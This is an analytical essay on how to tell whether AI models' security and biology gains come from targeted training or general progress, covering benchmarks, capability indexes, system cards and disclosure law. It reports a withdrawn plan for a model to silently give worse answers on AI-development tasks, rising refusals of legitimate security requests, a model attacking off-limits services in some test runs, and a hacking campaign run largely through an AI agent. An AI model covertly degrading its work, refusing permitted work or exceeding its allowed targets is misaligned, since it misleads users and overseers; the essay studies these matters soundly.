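Restrictions added at deployment don't change the model's underlying skill. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic gave Fable 5 extra classifiers so it could be offered to the general public. When a classifier detects a request about a restricted subject such as security, the app passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Fable 5 therefore scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on security tests. Only the few people with access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can compare them to measure the effect of the safeguards directly, without a second training run.

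Anthropic at first handled requests for help building frontier language models differently. It worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, so it wanted to limit Fable 5's help with tasks such as designing the systems that spread training across many chips. According to the original system card, which Willison (2026) quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* the day after its release, these limits would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively.

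The card named three methods Anthropic could use: altering the user's prompt, adding a steering vector (numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or switching in a small set of specially trained parameters. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to serve its maker's goals, and many researchers were angry. On June 11, two days after publishing the card, Anthropic changed it to describe a fallback to an Opus model.

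The difference between the two versions matters for explaining a change in scores. A tester who sees the fallback notice can set those tasks aside. Under the original policy, the tester would have seen plausible but worse answers, with no refusals to count. They would naturally have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at this kind of engineering, perhaps because Anthropic hadn't trained it for the work or because other training had damaged the skill. The low share of traffic affected wouldn't have prevented this mistake, since a benchmark on training large models could have triggered the restriction on nearly every task.

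### From a lowered domain to the cause of a rise

A filtering experiment is an ablation of a single model, so it doesn't explain why a new model beats an old one. Even a successful filter doesn't prove that a domain improves because of its own data.

Suppose two models train on the same collection of vulnerability reports:

| Security score | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| With the reports | 40 | 60 |
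| Without the reports | 30 | 35 |

Removing the reports lowers the new model's score by 25 points, so its skill depends heavily on them. Yet the developer added no reports between the two models, and the 20-point rise came entirely from better general training. Without the reports, that training would have raised the score by only 5 points. The developer could truthfully call the rise incidental, though a critic would also be right that most of it needed security data. Rathi and Radford's results follow the same pattern, because the medical text helped their larger models more.

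The reverse inference also has a weakness. If a model improves in a domain after its developer withheld practice, that is good evidence that performance there depends partly on general skills, and Opus 5 is the best example so far. But its pretraining data almost certainly still included text about security. Its improvement therefore shows that the skill can grow a great deal without deliberate practice, but reveals very little about how it would have grown without that text.

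No one seems to have published a filtering experiment on security text, and the results for biology and medicine may not carry over well. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and much less well for broad tendencies such as toxicity. Security involves both. A model looking for a bug can read the program's source code and run experiments, much like the filtered models that did well once they had the abstract. Security writing also overlaps with ordinary programming, in bug reports and patches for example, so an aggressive filter would probably damage coding as Anthropic's filter damaged chemistry and biology.

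I suspect that a model trained without security text would still find many bugs but would turn far fewer of them into working attacks, because the techniques for getting past a browser's defences are specialised and appear in relatively few places. If it also found few bugs, that would be strong evidence against the idea that security ability comes mainly from general programming skill.

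## How much of a domain's rise does general improvement account for?

People outside the company that developed a released model can't retrain it with one part of the training left out, but they can compare its improvement in one domain with its improvement in others. If its security score, for example, rose about as much as its other scores would suggest, general improvement may be enough to explain the rise. A much larger rise probably had an additional cause.

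### Why scores rise together

A model that beats another at maths will usually beat it at programming too. In Epoch AI's benchmark data, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 means both rank the models identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The median is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as maths, and still 0.68 for two in different categories. People's results on mental tests follow the same pattern, which led the psychologist Charles Spearman to propose a general factor of intelligence in 1904.

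Models' scores in different domains rise together partly because models differ so much in size and age. A large model from 2025 beats a small one from 2020 at almost everything, much as older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies than younger ones. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and concluded that the main factor behind them appeared to be a stand-in for model size.

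Scores may move together less closely among models of similar size and age, which are the ones people usually want to compare. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) divided models by release date and measured how much of the variation on four benchmarks a single factor could explain. The factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onward. Krakauer links the drop to the arrival of models that specialise in reasoning. But four models is a very small sample, and by then the best models scored close to the maximum on several of these benchmarks, so noise could make up more of the remaining variation.

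Developers may also improve many skills at once because their customers want all of them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers improve each one with its own data and training. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds, but the difference matters for attribution because in a contingent world, "general improvement" consists of many deliberate improvements made at the same time.

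### From many scores to one number

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used this common movement to predict how well models would perform. They analyzed the scores of 77 pretrained models on standard benchmarks with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three about 97%. Within a family of models, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. The researchers could use weaker models' results to predict how well GPT-4 would do on multi-step tasks with tools.

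Their method needs a nearly complete table of scores, and today's leading models have rarely taken all the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this with a formula that became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they have no test in common, as long as other models link their tests.

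The index's units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Benchmarks with steeper slopes show larger score gains for the same rise in the index, at least in the middle of their range. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles). When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the developer had worked on puzzles, although the same general improvement predicts both gains.

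### Predicting a domain score

Suppose a new model's general index is 10 points higher than its predecessor's. In the past, models gained 1.2 points on a security test for every index point, but this model gained 20. The prediction is 12 points, which leaves

residual = 20 − (1.2 × 10) = 8 points.

The residual is the part of a domain score, or here of its rise, that general capability does not predict. Before looking for a cause, an evaluator should check whether a residual of 8 points is unusual. If models typically score about 4 points above or below what general capability predicts, the predicted difference between two models will typically be off by 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points. A residual of 8 points or more in either direction would then occur about one time in six. Some of the 8 points may also come from an unusually low score for the old model.

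The rate of 1.2 can be wrong too. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and measured how fast scores rise with model size. The variation in this rate across benchmarks and kinds of model was almost as large as the average rate, whereas the link between size and the general factor was very stable. Borrowing a rate from another benchmark or another developer's models is therefore risky. Estimating it from one developer's earlier models on one benchmark avoids this problem but may leave only three or four data points.

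Scores also can't rise at a constant rate near the top or bottom of a test. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.05, ten index points would raise a score of 40 to about 52, but a score of 85 only to about 90. Evaluators can allow for this by converting scores into ability. On that benchmark, a rise from 40 to 60 normally takes about 16 index points, so the new model gained about 16 points of ability on the security test while its general index rose by 10.

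Even then, the answer depends on the shape of the curve. Epoch AI treats its index as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But according to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. This is a particular problem for new frontier models, because they are often better than every model in the data and predictions for them have to be extrapolated.

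### A separate index for each domain

Epoch applies the same conversion to whole domains. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates a model's ability from its scores in one domain. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on maths as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160.

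The difference between a domain index and the general index is a kind of residual. It can show that one model jumped ahead in a domain, or that one company's models went from below average to above average in it. But Epoch scales all the domain indexes to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so if every developer's models improved twice as fast at security as at everything else, the security index would not show it.

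The general index includes almost no security benchmarks, so Epoch has to add them to build a security index. Having so few helps with attribution, because security training can affect the general index only by improving other skills. By contrast, SWE-bench Verified is part of the general index, so a developer that trains for it raises both the benchmark score and the index used to predict that score.

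### Epoch's security index of June 2026

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure how well models write exploits. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so on the earlier trend, a model this good at security would have arrived around November 2026, with a 90% interval of July 2026 to May 2027.

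Comparing a model's security performance with the trend over time doesn't account for its general capability, so a lead on security may partly reflect a lead on everything. For example, if Mythos Preview had been 4 months ahead on the general index, only about 3 months of its 7-month lead on security would be specific to security.

Some evidence suggests that the model was early in general. To find out whether AI was speeding up its research, Anthropic introduced its own version of Epoch's index in the Mythos Preview system card, based on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It found that its best models had recently been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the timeline. This faster overall improvement probably accounts for some of the 7 months.

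It is hard to tell how much, because few of Anthropic's benchmarks were difficult enough for Mythos Preview and the error bars on its score are large. Anthropic says a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model's strengths more or less prominent, and that the change in slope "does not, on its own, tell us why" progress sped up. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI. It gave further details only to external reviewers, so readers have to take this explanation largely on trust.

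### Saturation and the choice of benchmarks

Saturation makes it hard to place a model on the index. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the difference between 50% and 52% is less than one index point, but the difference between 97% and 99% is about 11. A 2-percentage-point difference on Cybench is less than one of its 40 tasks.

Early comparisons found GPT-5.5 about equal to Mythos Preview, partly because many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated and some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in ability. The version released in April did much better on newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Much of its lead in the index comes from those two tests, AISI's simulated company networks, and a set of smart contracts (programs that control money on a blockchain) that thieves had exploited. With only the older benchmarks, Epoch would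 probably have found a smaller lead.

A benchmark's maximum achievable score can also be below 100%. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its 898 vulnerabilities allow a full takeover of the program. A perfect model would therefore score around 65%, and the formula would wrongly place it only a little above the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score and found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results. For CyberGym, it set the maximum at 95% because about one description in twenty is too vague, though it suspects the true maximum is lower.

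The benchmarks cover security unevenly. Only one deals explicitly with defence, and Epoch knew of no public, unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. The 7-month lead therefore mostly reflects exploit writing. Epoch considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget. An index built mainly from bug-finding tests could have given quite a different lead.

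Testing conditions also differed. Many of the scores are success rates for a single attempt, but models got eight attempts on the smart contracts and twelve on one of OpenAI's tests. Epoch also had to leave out a result in Mythos Preview's favour. The model completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, when no other model had completed it, but AISI had not published the average number of steps, which Epoch needed for the index.

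### What the general factor leaves out

A general factor doesn't fully account for benchmark scores. Hardy and colleagues found that adding a separate factor for each benchmark described the scores better. As models grew, progress on one benchmark sometimes went with worse performance on another.

Some of the variation that general improvement doesn't explain is associated with which company made the model. When Epoch analysed its own benchmark data in 2025, the first component captured about half of the variation. The second, which was only borderline significant, had positive weights for tasks such as simulated office work and operating a computer, and negative weights for understanding videos and very hard maths. The five highest-scoring models on this second component were all Anthropic's and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so Epoch called it "Claudiness".

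Epoch reads this pattern as a sign that Anthropic made its models this way on purpose, and as slight evidence for the contingent world. If one underlying ability determined performance in every domain, Anthropic's focus on programming should have made its models exceptional at advanced maths too. The pattern also means that one good result on an agentic task shows little about a new Claude model, since earlier ones already scored above the prediction there. A change in the residual from one Claude model to the next would be more informative.

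Ho and colleagues found a similar split on individual benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its ability predicted on SWE-benchVerified. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things. The SWE-bench Verified result is even weaker evidence, because OpenAI later found that its own models, Anthropic's and Google's had memorised some of the answers.

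Experimental evidence also indicates that unequal practice produces residuals. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave every model the same benchmark-specific fine-tuning before testing. A single factor then described the scores almost completely. So when a model does unexpectedly well on one test, part of the reason may be that it has had more practice at that kind of task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that this method is limited for reasoning tasks, because the comparison depends heavily on which practice data researchers choose.

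### Can a residual reveal targeting?

A large residual suggests that something specific to the domain changed, but the developer may not have intended the change. An unnoticed addition to the training data, a looser filter or leaked test questions could each raise one domain's score far more than the general index.

A large residual can also come from the choice of predictor. The general index averages over many subjects, and security depends much more on programming than on geography. Suppose the model in the earlier example gained 15 points on a programming index, and security scores normally rise by 1.2 points for each point on that index. The programming gain would then predict 18 of the 20 points, leaving a residual of 2. Anyone who attributes a rise to targeted training should first try to predict it from the most closely related domains.

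A small residual doesn't prove that a domain was untargeted, because targeted training can also raise the general index. For example, a developer's other training might have raised the index by 6 points and the security score by 7.2. If the developer adds security exercises that also make the model better at debugging and at working alone for hours, the index might instead rise by 10 points and the security score by 13. The predicted rise in the security score is then 12 points, so the residual is only 1 point, even though the exercises added 5.8. Using a programming index as the predictor could make this problem worse, since security training can improve ordinary programming.

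The prediction also includes the effects of practices common to most developers. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found that newer models scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, than older models trained with the same computing power. This looked like a general improvement in training methods, but the advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how much each model had been trained on this kind of task. Many developers had added material relevant to the test, so a new model with the usual amount of such training would have looked ordinary among its contemporaries.

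The same thing may be happening in security. OpenAI said in early 2026 that it had directly trained GPT‑5.3‑Codex to find vulnerabilities. If models with such training helped set the trend, a new model with just as much security training could still land on the trend line, and a model without any could fall below it even though its security skills had improved.

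## How do developers and evaluators explain such changes?

Outsiders have to infer from scores why a capability improved. The developer has records of the data and tasks it used in training, and could rule out several explanations at once by publishing them. But it usually publishes only a sentence or two in a launch announcement or system card, with little evidence about the cause.

### Official statements

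In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic reported higher scores on all security evaluations. It wrote that this was "to be expected given general improvements in coding capability" and in long, independent work. Anthropic stated this expectation alongside the results, so the results don't test it.

A developer can also know why a skill improved and still misjudge how strong it has become. The experts who tested Sonnet 4.5 judged it unable to carry out advanced or mostly autonomous attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that intruders had used Claude Code, its programming agent, for 80–90% of the tactical work in a hacking campaign. It had detected the campaign before releasing Sonnet 4.5, so the intruders used an earlier and presumably weaker model. They relied mostly on standard tools, so the experts may have been right about advanced attacks,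 but they probably underestimated how much the model could do on its own.

OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that GPT‑5.3‑Codex was its first model "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". OpenAI can be certain of this because it did the training. But the statement is not yet an attribution, since OpenAI didn't say how much of the model's improvement came from that training.

The published scores don't show an unusually large gain in security either. On capture-the-flag challenges, GPT‑5.3‑Codex scored 77.6%, up from 67.4% for GPT‑5.2‑Codex. It gained more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work (64.0% to 77.3%), and far more on OSWorld-Verified, which tests operating a computer (38.2% to 64.7%). Its error rate fell by 31% in security, 37% on the command line and 43% in computer use. A reader couldn't tell from these figures that security was the domain with the new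 training. A test of finding vulnerabilities alone might have shown a larger gain, because capture-the-flag challenges also require exploiting them.

OpenAI is just as direct about useful skills in biology. Its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) calls the company's first life-sciences model "purpose-built". Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's research in this area, told reporters that the company had designed the model to reason better in fields like biochemistry and genomics, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers the newest model in the series.

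Yet OpenAI called a biology skill in its general models "intrinsic" in the title of *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which suggests that the skill belongs to the models themselves. The models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, and laboratory tests found evidence that designs bound to five targets. But "intrinsic" could mean only that the models didn't need a specialised protein-design program. A skill can be intrinsic in that sense even if it comes from training on proteins.

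Developers sometimes report a large change without giving its cause. Anthropic did this in the introduction to the security chapter for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 general model, begins by reporting a "significant step up in cyber capabilities", then describes the protections OpenAI added in response rather than the training behind the change.

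| Model | Date | Claim about training | Hedge | Evidence offered | Decision alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sept 2025 | Security gain "to be expected" from general progress | Weak | Higher scores across security tests | No fixed security threshold; policy said strong skill "may" need more safeguards |
| GPT‑5.3‑Codex | Feb 2026 | Directly trained to find vulnerabilities | None | Company's own statement; security score up 10.2 points | High security rating and extra safeguards, as a precaution |
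| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | June 2026 | Added biology data unrelated to AI self-improvement | None | Short description of the data | Reused GPT-5.5's self-improvement assessment |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | No deliberate security training; skill "likely emerges from its general capabilities" | Strong on the cause, weaker on the training | Four security tests | Safeguards like those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
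| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 2026 | None in the security chapter's introduction | – | Strongest security results up to then | Two levels of safeguards |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | Oct 2026 | Newest model in a "purpose-built" series | None | Life-science tests | Access for vetted organisations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Nov 2026 | Trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities | None | Tests against GPT-6 Astra; flaws found in Firefox | Top risk rating; access for selected customers |

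The difference in hedging is reasonable because OpenAI's statements are mostly about what it trained, which it knows. Anthropic's statement about Sonnet 5 also covers what caused the skill, which nobody can be sure of without a comparison run. "Likely" is therefore appropriate, although the claim would be more useful if Anthropic had named its evidence.

### Did the safeguards depend on the explanation?

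In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic says it chose lighter safeguards because Sonnet 5 is much less capable at security than Claude Mythos 5. It scales safeguards to what a model can do and how much help the model would give an attacker beyond what other tools already offer. The executive summary places Anthropic's claim about training directly before its choice of safeguards, so a hasty reader could wrongly conclude that the safeguards are lighter because the model's security skill was unintended.

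The scores support that explanation. On ExploitBench, a test that divides browser attacks into 16 steps, Sonnet 5 completed an average of 4.18 steps when the testing software urged it to keep trying. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 5.56 and Mythos 5 completed 10.80. Mythos 5 produced 132 complete attacks, while Sonnet 5 produced none. On the test of finding unknown flaws in open-source software, Sonnet 5 made no progress on 45.5% of targets, compared with 38.5% for Opus 4.8 and 20% for Mythos 5.

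Anthropic therefore blocks clearly malicious requests and exploit development for Sonnet 5 by default, but allows requests to find vulnerabilities. With these blocks on, the model scored zero on the open-source, CyberGym and Firefox tests. If Anthropic had trained Sonnet 5 on security tasks and it had reached the same scores, the same rule would have led to the same safeguards.

Anthropic also tested Sonnet 5 less than it tested its strongest models. For biology, it ran only automated tests, without expert attackers or trials of how much the model helps people. For AI research, it didn't run a new staff survey or calculate the model's general capability index. Anthropic said it did less in both areas because Sonnet 5 doesn't advance the frontier. The model scored below Mythos 5 on all five automated AI research tasks and above Opus 4.7 on only one.

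Developers can reasonably use quick tests to decide whether to run more extensive ones. But the extensive tests exist partly because quick ones miss things, and a model whose average score is below the frontier may still be unusually strong at one skill. Cutting tests because a model wasn't trained for a domain would be riskier, since the experiments on transfer show that untargeted skills can improve a lot.

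OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by giving GPT-5.5 further training on life-science data. In the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company wrote that the added biology data was "unrelated to AI self-improvement". It therefore relied on its earlier assessment of GPT-5.5, in which that model had fallen below the High threshold for that risk.

Here the decision did depend on a claim about training. It was probably safe, because the new model began as GPT-5.5 and the extra training was narrow. Still, "unrelated" refers to the subject of the data, and skills can transfer between unrelated subjects. Ritchie and colleagues trained their model on office tasks that included no software engineering, and it became better at software engineering. OpenAI tests GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on long genomics analyses that require planning, data checks and modelling, and training for such work could plausibly help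 with AI research. Rerunning a few of the self-improvement tests on the new model would have settled the question. OpenAI's addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 has a separate heading for AI self-improvement.

### Explanations for lower scores

Developers also explain drops in scores, though not always the largest ones. Anthropic attributed Sonnet 5's slightly lower score on the long virology task (0.79, against 0.82 for Opus 4.7) partly to limits on the model's requests to outside databases.

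According to Anthropic, the limits affected 3.33% of trials. If those trials would otherwise have scored about 0.82 and instead scored zero, the limits lowered the model's score by 2.7 points, which is nearly the whole gap. This is a good explanation because someone could fix the fault and rerun the test.

The much larger fall was in security, on CyberGym, where Sonnet 5 reproduced 52.7% of known vulnerabilities, down from 65.2% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. With 1,507 tasks, this 12.5-point fall is about seven times its standard error, so chance can't account for it. The share of tasks in which the model caused any crash also dropped, from 79.3% to 65.4%. Anthropic reported the fall without explaining it, in a chapter that describes Sonnet 5's security skills as generally stronger than Sonnet 4.6's.

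That description fits the other three tests, although the gain on the Firefox test was small enough to be luck. But general improvement can't by itself explain why one security score fell. Refusals may explain it, even though Anthropic ran the test with its safeguards off, because turning off the classifiers that block requests doesn't undo a model's training to decline them. In separate tests of security requests in Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Forgetting could also explain the lower score, as could a change in how long the model works before giving up. Counting refusals in the transcripts would quickly show whether they caused the drop.

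OpenAI attributed a shortfall in GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to a lack of specific training. The model matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every biology risk test except a set of virology troubleshooting questions. It did worse on some tests than GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing power to answer. OpenAI wrote that it expected the model to trail the Pro version because GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was "not specifically trained on virology or biothreat creation".

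This explains why the model might not have improved at virology, but not why a model that started as GPT-5.5 would do worse than GPT-5.5. Either the life-science training damaged the skill or changed how the model answers, or the difference is noise. The comparison with GPT-5.5 Pro doesn't help distinguish between these explanations, because Pro's larger computing budget could produce that gap on its own.

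GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on a test of laboratory work, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. Part of this gain could come from fewer refusals, because OpenAI had also trained the new model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI uses another of its tests, LifeSciBench, both to guide development of the series and to measure it. A rise on LifeSciBench is therefore a deliberate change, but scores on tests that OpenAI didn't use to guide development would be better evidence of how far the skill extends.

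### What outside testers can conclude

Outside evaluators usually describe what changed without explaining why. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, examined OpenAI's newest flagship model before its release in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes "mixed changes relative to earlier models" rather than a clear improvement.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a virology test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. It also improved slightly on a test about human pathogens but scored lower on molecular biology and on highly specialised biology questions. In a version without biological safeguards, its score for evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders fell from 72.8% to 69.8%. SecureBio left refused questions out of the knowledge scores, so refusals, a common cause of misleading declines, did not lower them.

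SecureBio had unusually good access to the model. OpenAI supplied several versions with different safeguards and advised on how to get the best performance from them. But SecureBio had only 18 days between receiving the model on October 26 and delivering its final report on November 13. Even with more time, it could not have run an ablation without OpenAI's training data, code and computing power.

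A tester in this position can offer only a conditional explanation. If OpenAI added virology material to the training data, that could account for the higher virology score. If it added none, the model may have become better at reading the test's images or at reasoning about laboratory problems. The lower molecular biology scores could be due to forgetting, a filter that removed too much, or partly noise. The scores fit all of these explanations, and only OpenAI can check which are correct. The UK's AI Security Institute has likewise suggested that security skill may be a by-product of general progress, and it too depends on developers for facts about training.

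Unpublished test questions can rule out memorisation as the explanation for a model's score. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test built on 21 private results from seven academics, in which the model has to predict whether each experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI could still have trained the model on thousands of similar predictions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes the model's data and training in a separate section from the chapters on its capabilities.

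Outsiders can better explain a change in capability when a developer releases two closely related models and explains how they differ. GPT-6 Cyber is GPT-6 Astra with extra training for vulnerability research. OpenAI says Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks, and an early search of Firefox with Cyber found 81 unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. But according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026), the security company Irregular tested both models and found them broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps.

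If OpenAI's account of the training is accurate, Irregular's comparison is close to an ablation of that extra training and suggests that it added skill mainly on long tasks. The clearest reported change is in behaviour. In a test that surrounds the target with tempting, easily hacked services, GPT-6 Cyber attacked something off limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. However, the comparison with Astra does not show how much security training Astra had already received. If it had received a lot, more might add little, and Astra's skill could still be largely the result of deliberate training.

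An evaluator can sometimes be useful without knowing what caused a change. SecureBio reported that, with OpenAI's outer filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in the DNA-screening test, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request, and SecureBio could confirm the repair by rerunning the test.

### The Simula criticism

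Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined how much outsiders can verify. They compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four of its earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for having "stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data".

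This matters for attribution because readers can discount the scores on leaked questions only if the developer reports which questions reached the training data.

Simula also found that Anthropic still discloses more about contamination than OpenAI and Google do. Together with the decline in Anthropic's own disclosure, this suggests that Anthropic's readers lost information they used to have, while readers of the other companies' cards never had as much.

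The researchers also made a broader complaint that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's best results, because these depend on private testing software, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. They found similar practices across the industry. In such cases, outsiders have to take the company's word for the rise as well as its cause. Simula also objected to the hidden limits that Anthropic had originally planned to put on Fable 5's help with AI development.

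### Incentives on both sides

A company has reason to describe a dangerous skill as unintended, because people are likely to blame it less for a side effect than for a skill it trained deliberately. When OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT‑5.3‑Codex to find vulnerabilities and rated it High, the headline of Goldman (2026), *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, also included a warning of "unprecedented cybersecurity risks".

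Calling the skill a by-product also makes restrictions look less useful. If better programming always brings better hacking, a rule against security training won't prevent models from learning to hack, and competitors' models will soon have the same skill. The explanation makes the company's general research look good too, because it implies that the model became capable enough to learn security without specific training.

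Describing a dangerous skill as unintended also has drawbacks for a company. The company may have failed to predict the skill as well, which is not reassuring. The explanation also offers little protection from a government that cares only about what the model can do. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds, and Anthropic shut both models down for everyone.

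When a skill is useful, developers usually have a commercial reason to say they trained for it. A drug company choosing a model wants to hear that it was built for drug discovery. OpenAI told reporters that a new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years to get from target discovery to approval in the United States, and that only one in ten drugs entering trials succeeds. A model that shortened this work would be valuable, and OpenAI introduced published prices for GPT-Rosalind in October 2026.

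Security skills are both dangerous and useful, which helps explain why companies describe them in opposite ways. OpenAI sells Codex Security, a service that looks for flaws in customers' code. It reports that the service has scanned more than 30 million code changes and that human reviewers have marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed. For customers of such a service, training a model to find vulnerabilities is a selling point. But an attacker can make the same request as a customer, as OpenAI acknowledges with the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". Describing the training as help for defenders lets the company advertise the skill while limiting alarm about it.

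The protein-design announcement is an exception to this pattern. A company that sells one general model may prefer its useful skills to look as if they emerged without targeted training, because customers can then hope to find more of them.

These statements may still be true. Anthropic may well have kept security tasks out of Sonnet 5's training, and OpenAI had little to gain from inventing a security programme. But a statement that serves a developer's interests deserves less weight than one that goes against them. Anthropic's denial is convenient, so readers need other evidence before they rely on it. OpenAI's admission raised awkward questions about risk, but it also helped to sell a product, so it went against the company's interests less than it first appears. The most credible statements would be specific ones that a former employee or a regulator could show to be wrong, such as the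 number of security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

### What developers must disclose

European and Californian law both require some disclosure about training data. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the model's training content, using an official template. The summary covers every stage of training, lists the main public datasets and the websites that supplied the most scraped material, and describes private and AI-generated data in general terms.

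In the summary for GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI ticked the box for more than a million hours for audio and again for video. It described the audio as a diverse public collection that includes "conversational, narrated, instructional, and informational material". These entries are so coarse that a developer could double its recordings of security lectures without changing either one.

Deliberate security training would be just as hard to spot. In the earlier example, a developer adds three thousand break-in exercises to the reinforcement learning. Its own staff or another model would probably write them, so they wouldn't appear in a list of websites. They would also be a tiny part of the data, and "programming and reasoning tasks" would be an accurate general description. A large purchase of vulnerability reports might be easier to notice, but developers can describe many private datasets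 in the template without naming them.

European regulators can learn much more than the public. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document how they obtained and selected their data, their main design choices, and what they designed the model to optimise for. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The code of practice for the most capable models also calls for a report on the training method and data, and on how these differ from those of the developer's other models. This is very close to the information needed to attribute a change in capability. But regulators have to protect trade secrets, so outside evaluators may never see it.

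One of two relevant California laws, AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including how the data serves the system's intended purpose. In principle, this covers the goal of the training as well as its contents, but a developer could describe the purpose of most security exercises as "to improve programming and reasoning". The law also exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, and a developer of a specialised defensive model might try to use this exemption.

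The other law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, covers catastrophic risk. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report on the risks of new models, but not to itemise their training data. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A false denial of security training might break that rule if it made a model seem safer than it was. The rule gives lawyers a reason to favour words like "likely" and "deliberately", so a hedge in a system card may reflect legal caution as much as scientific doubt.

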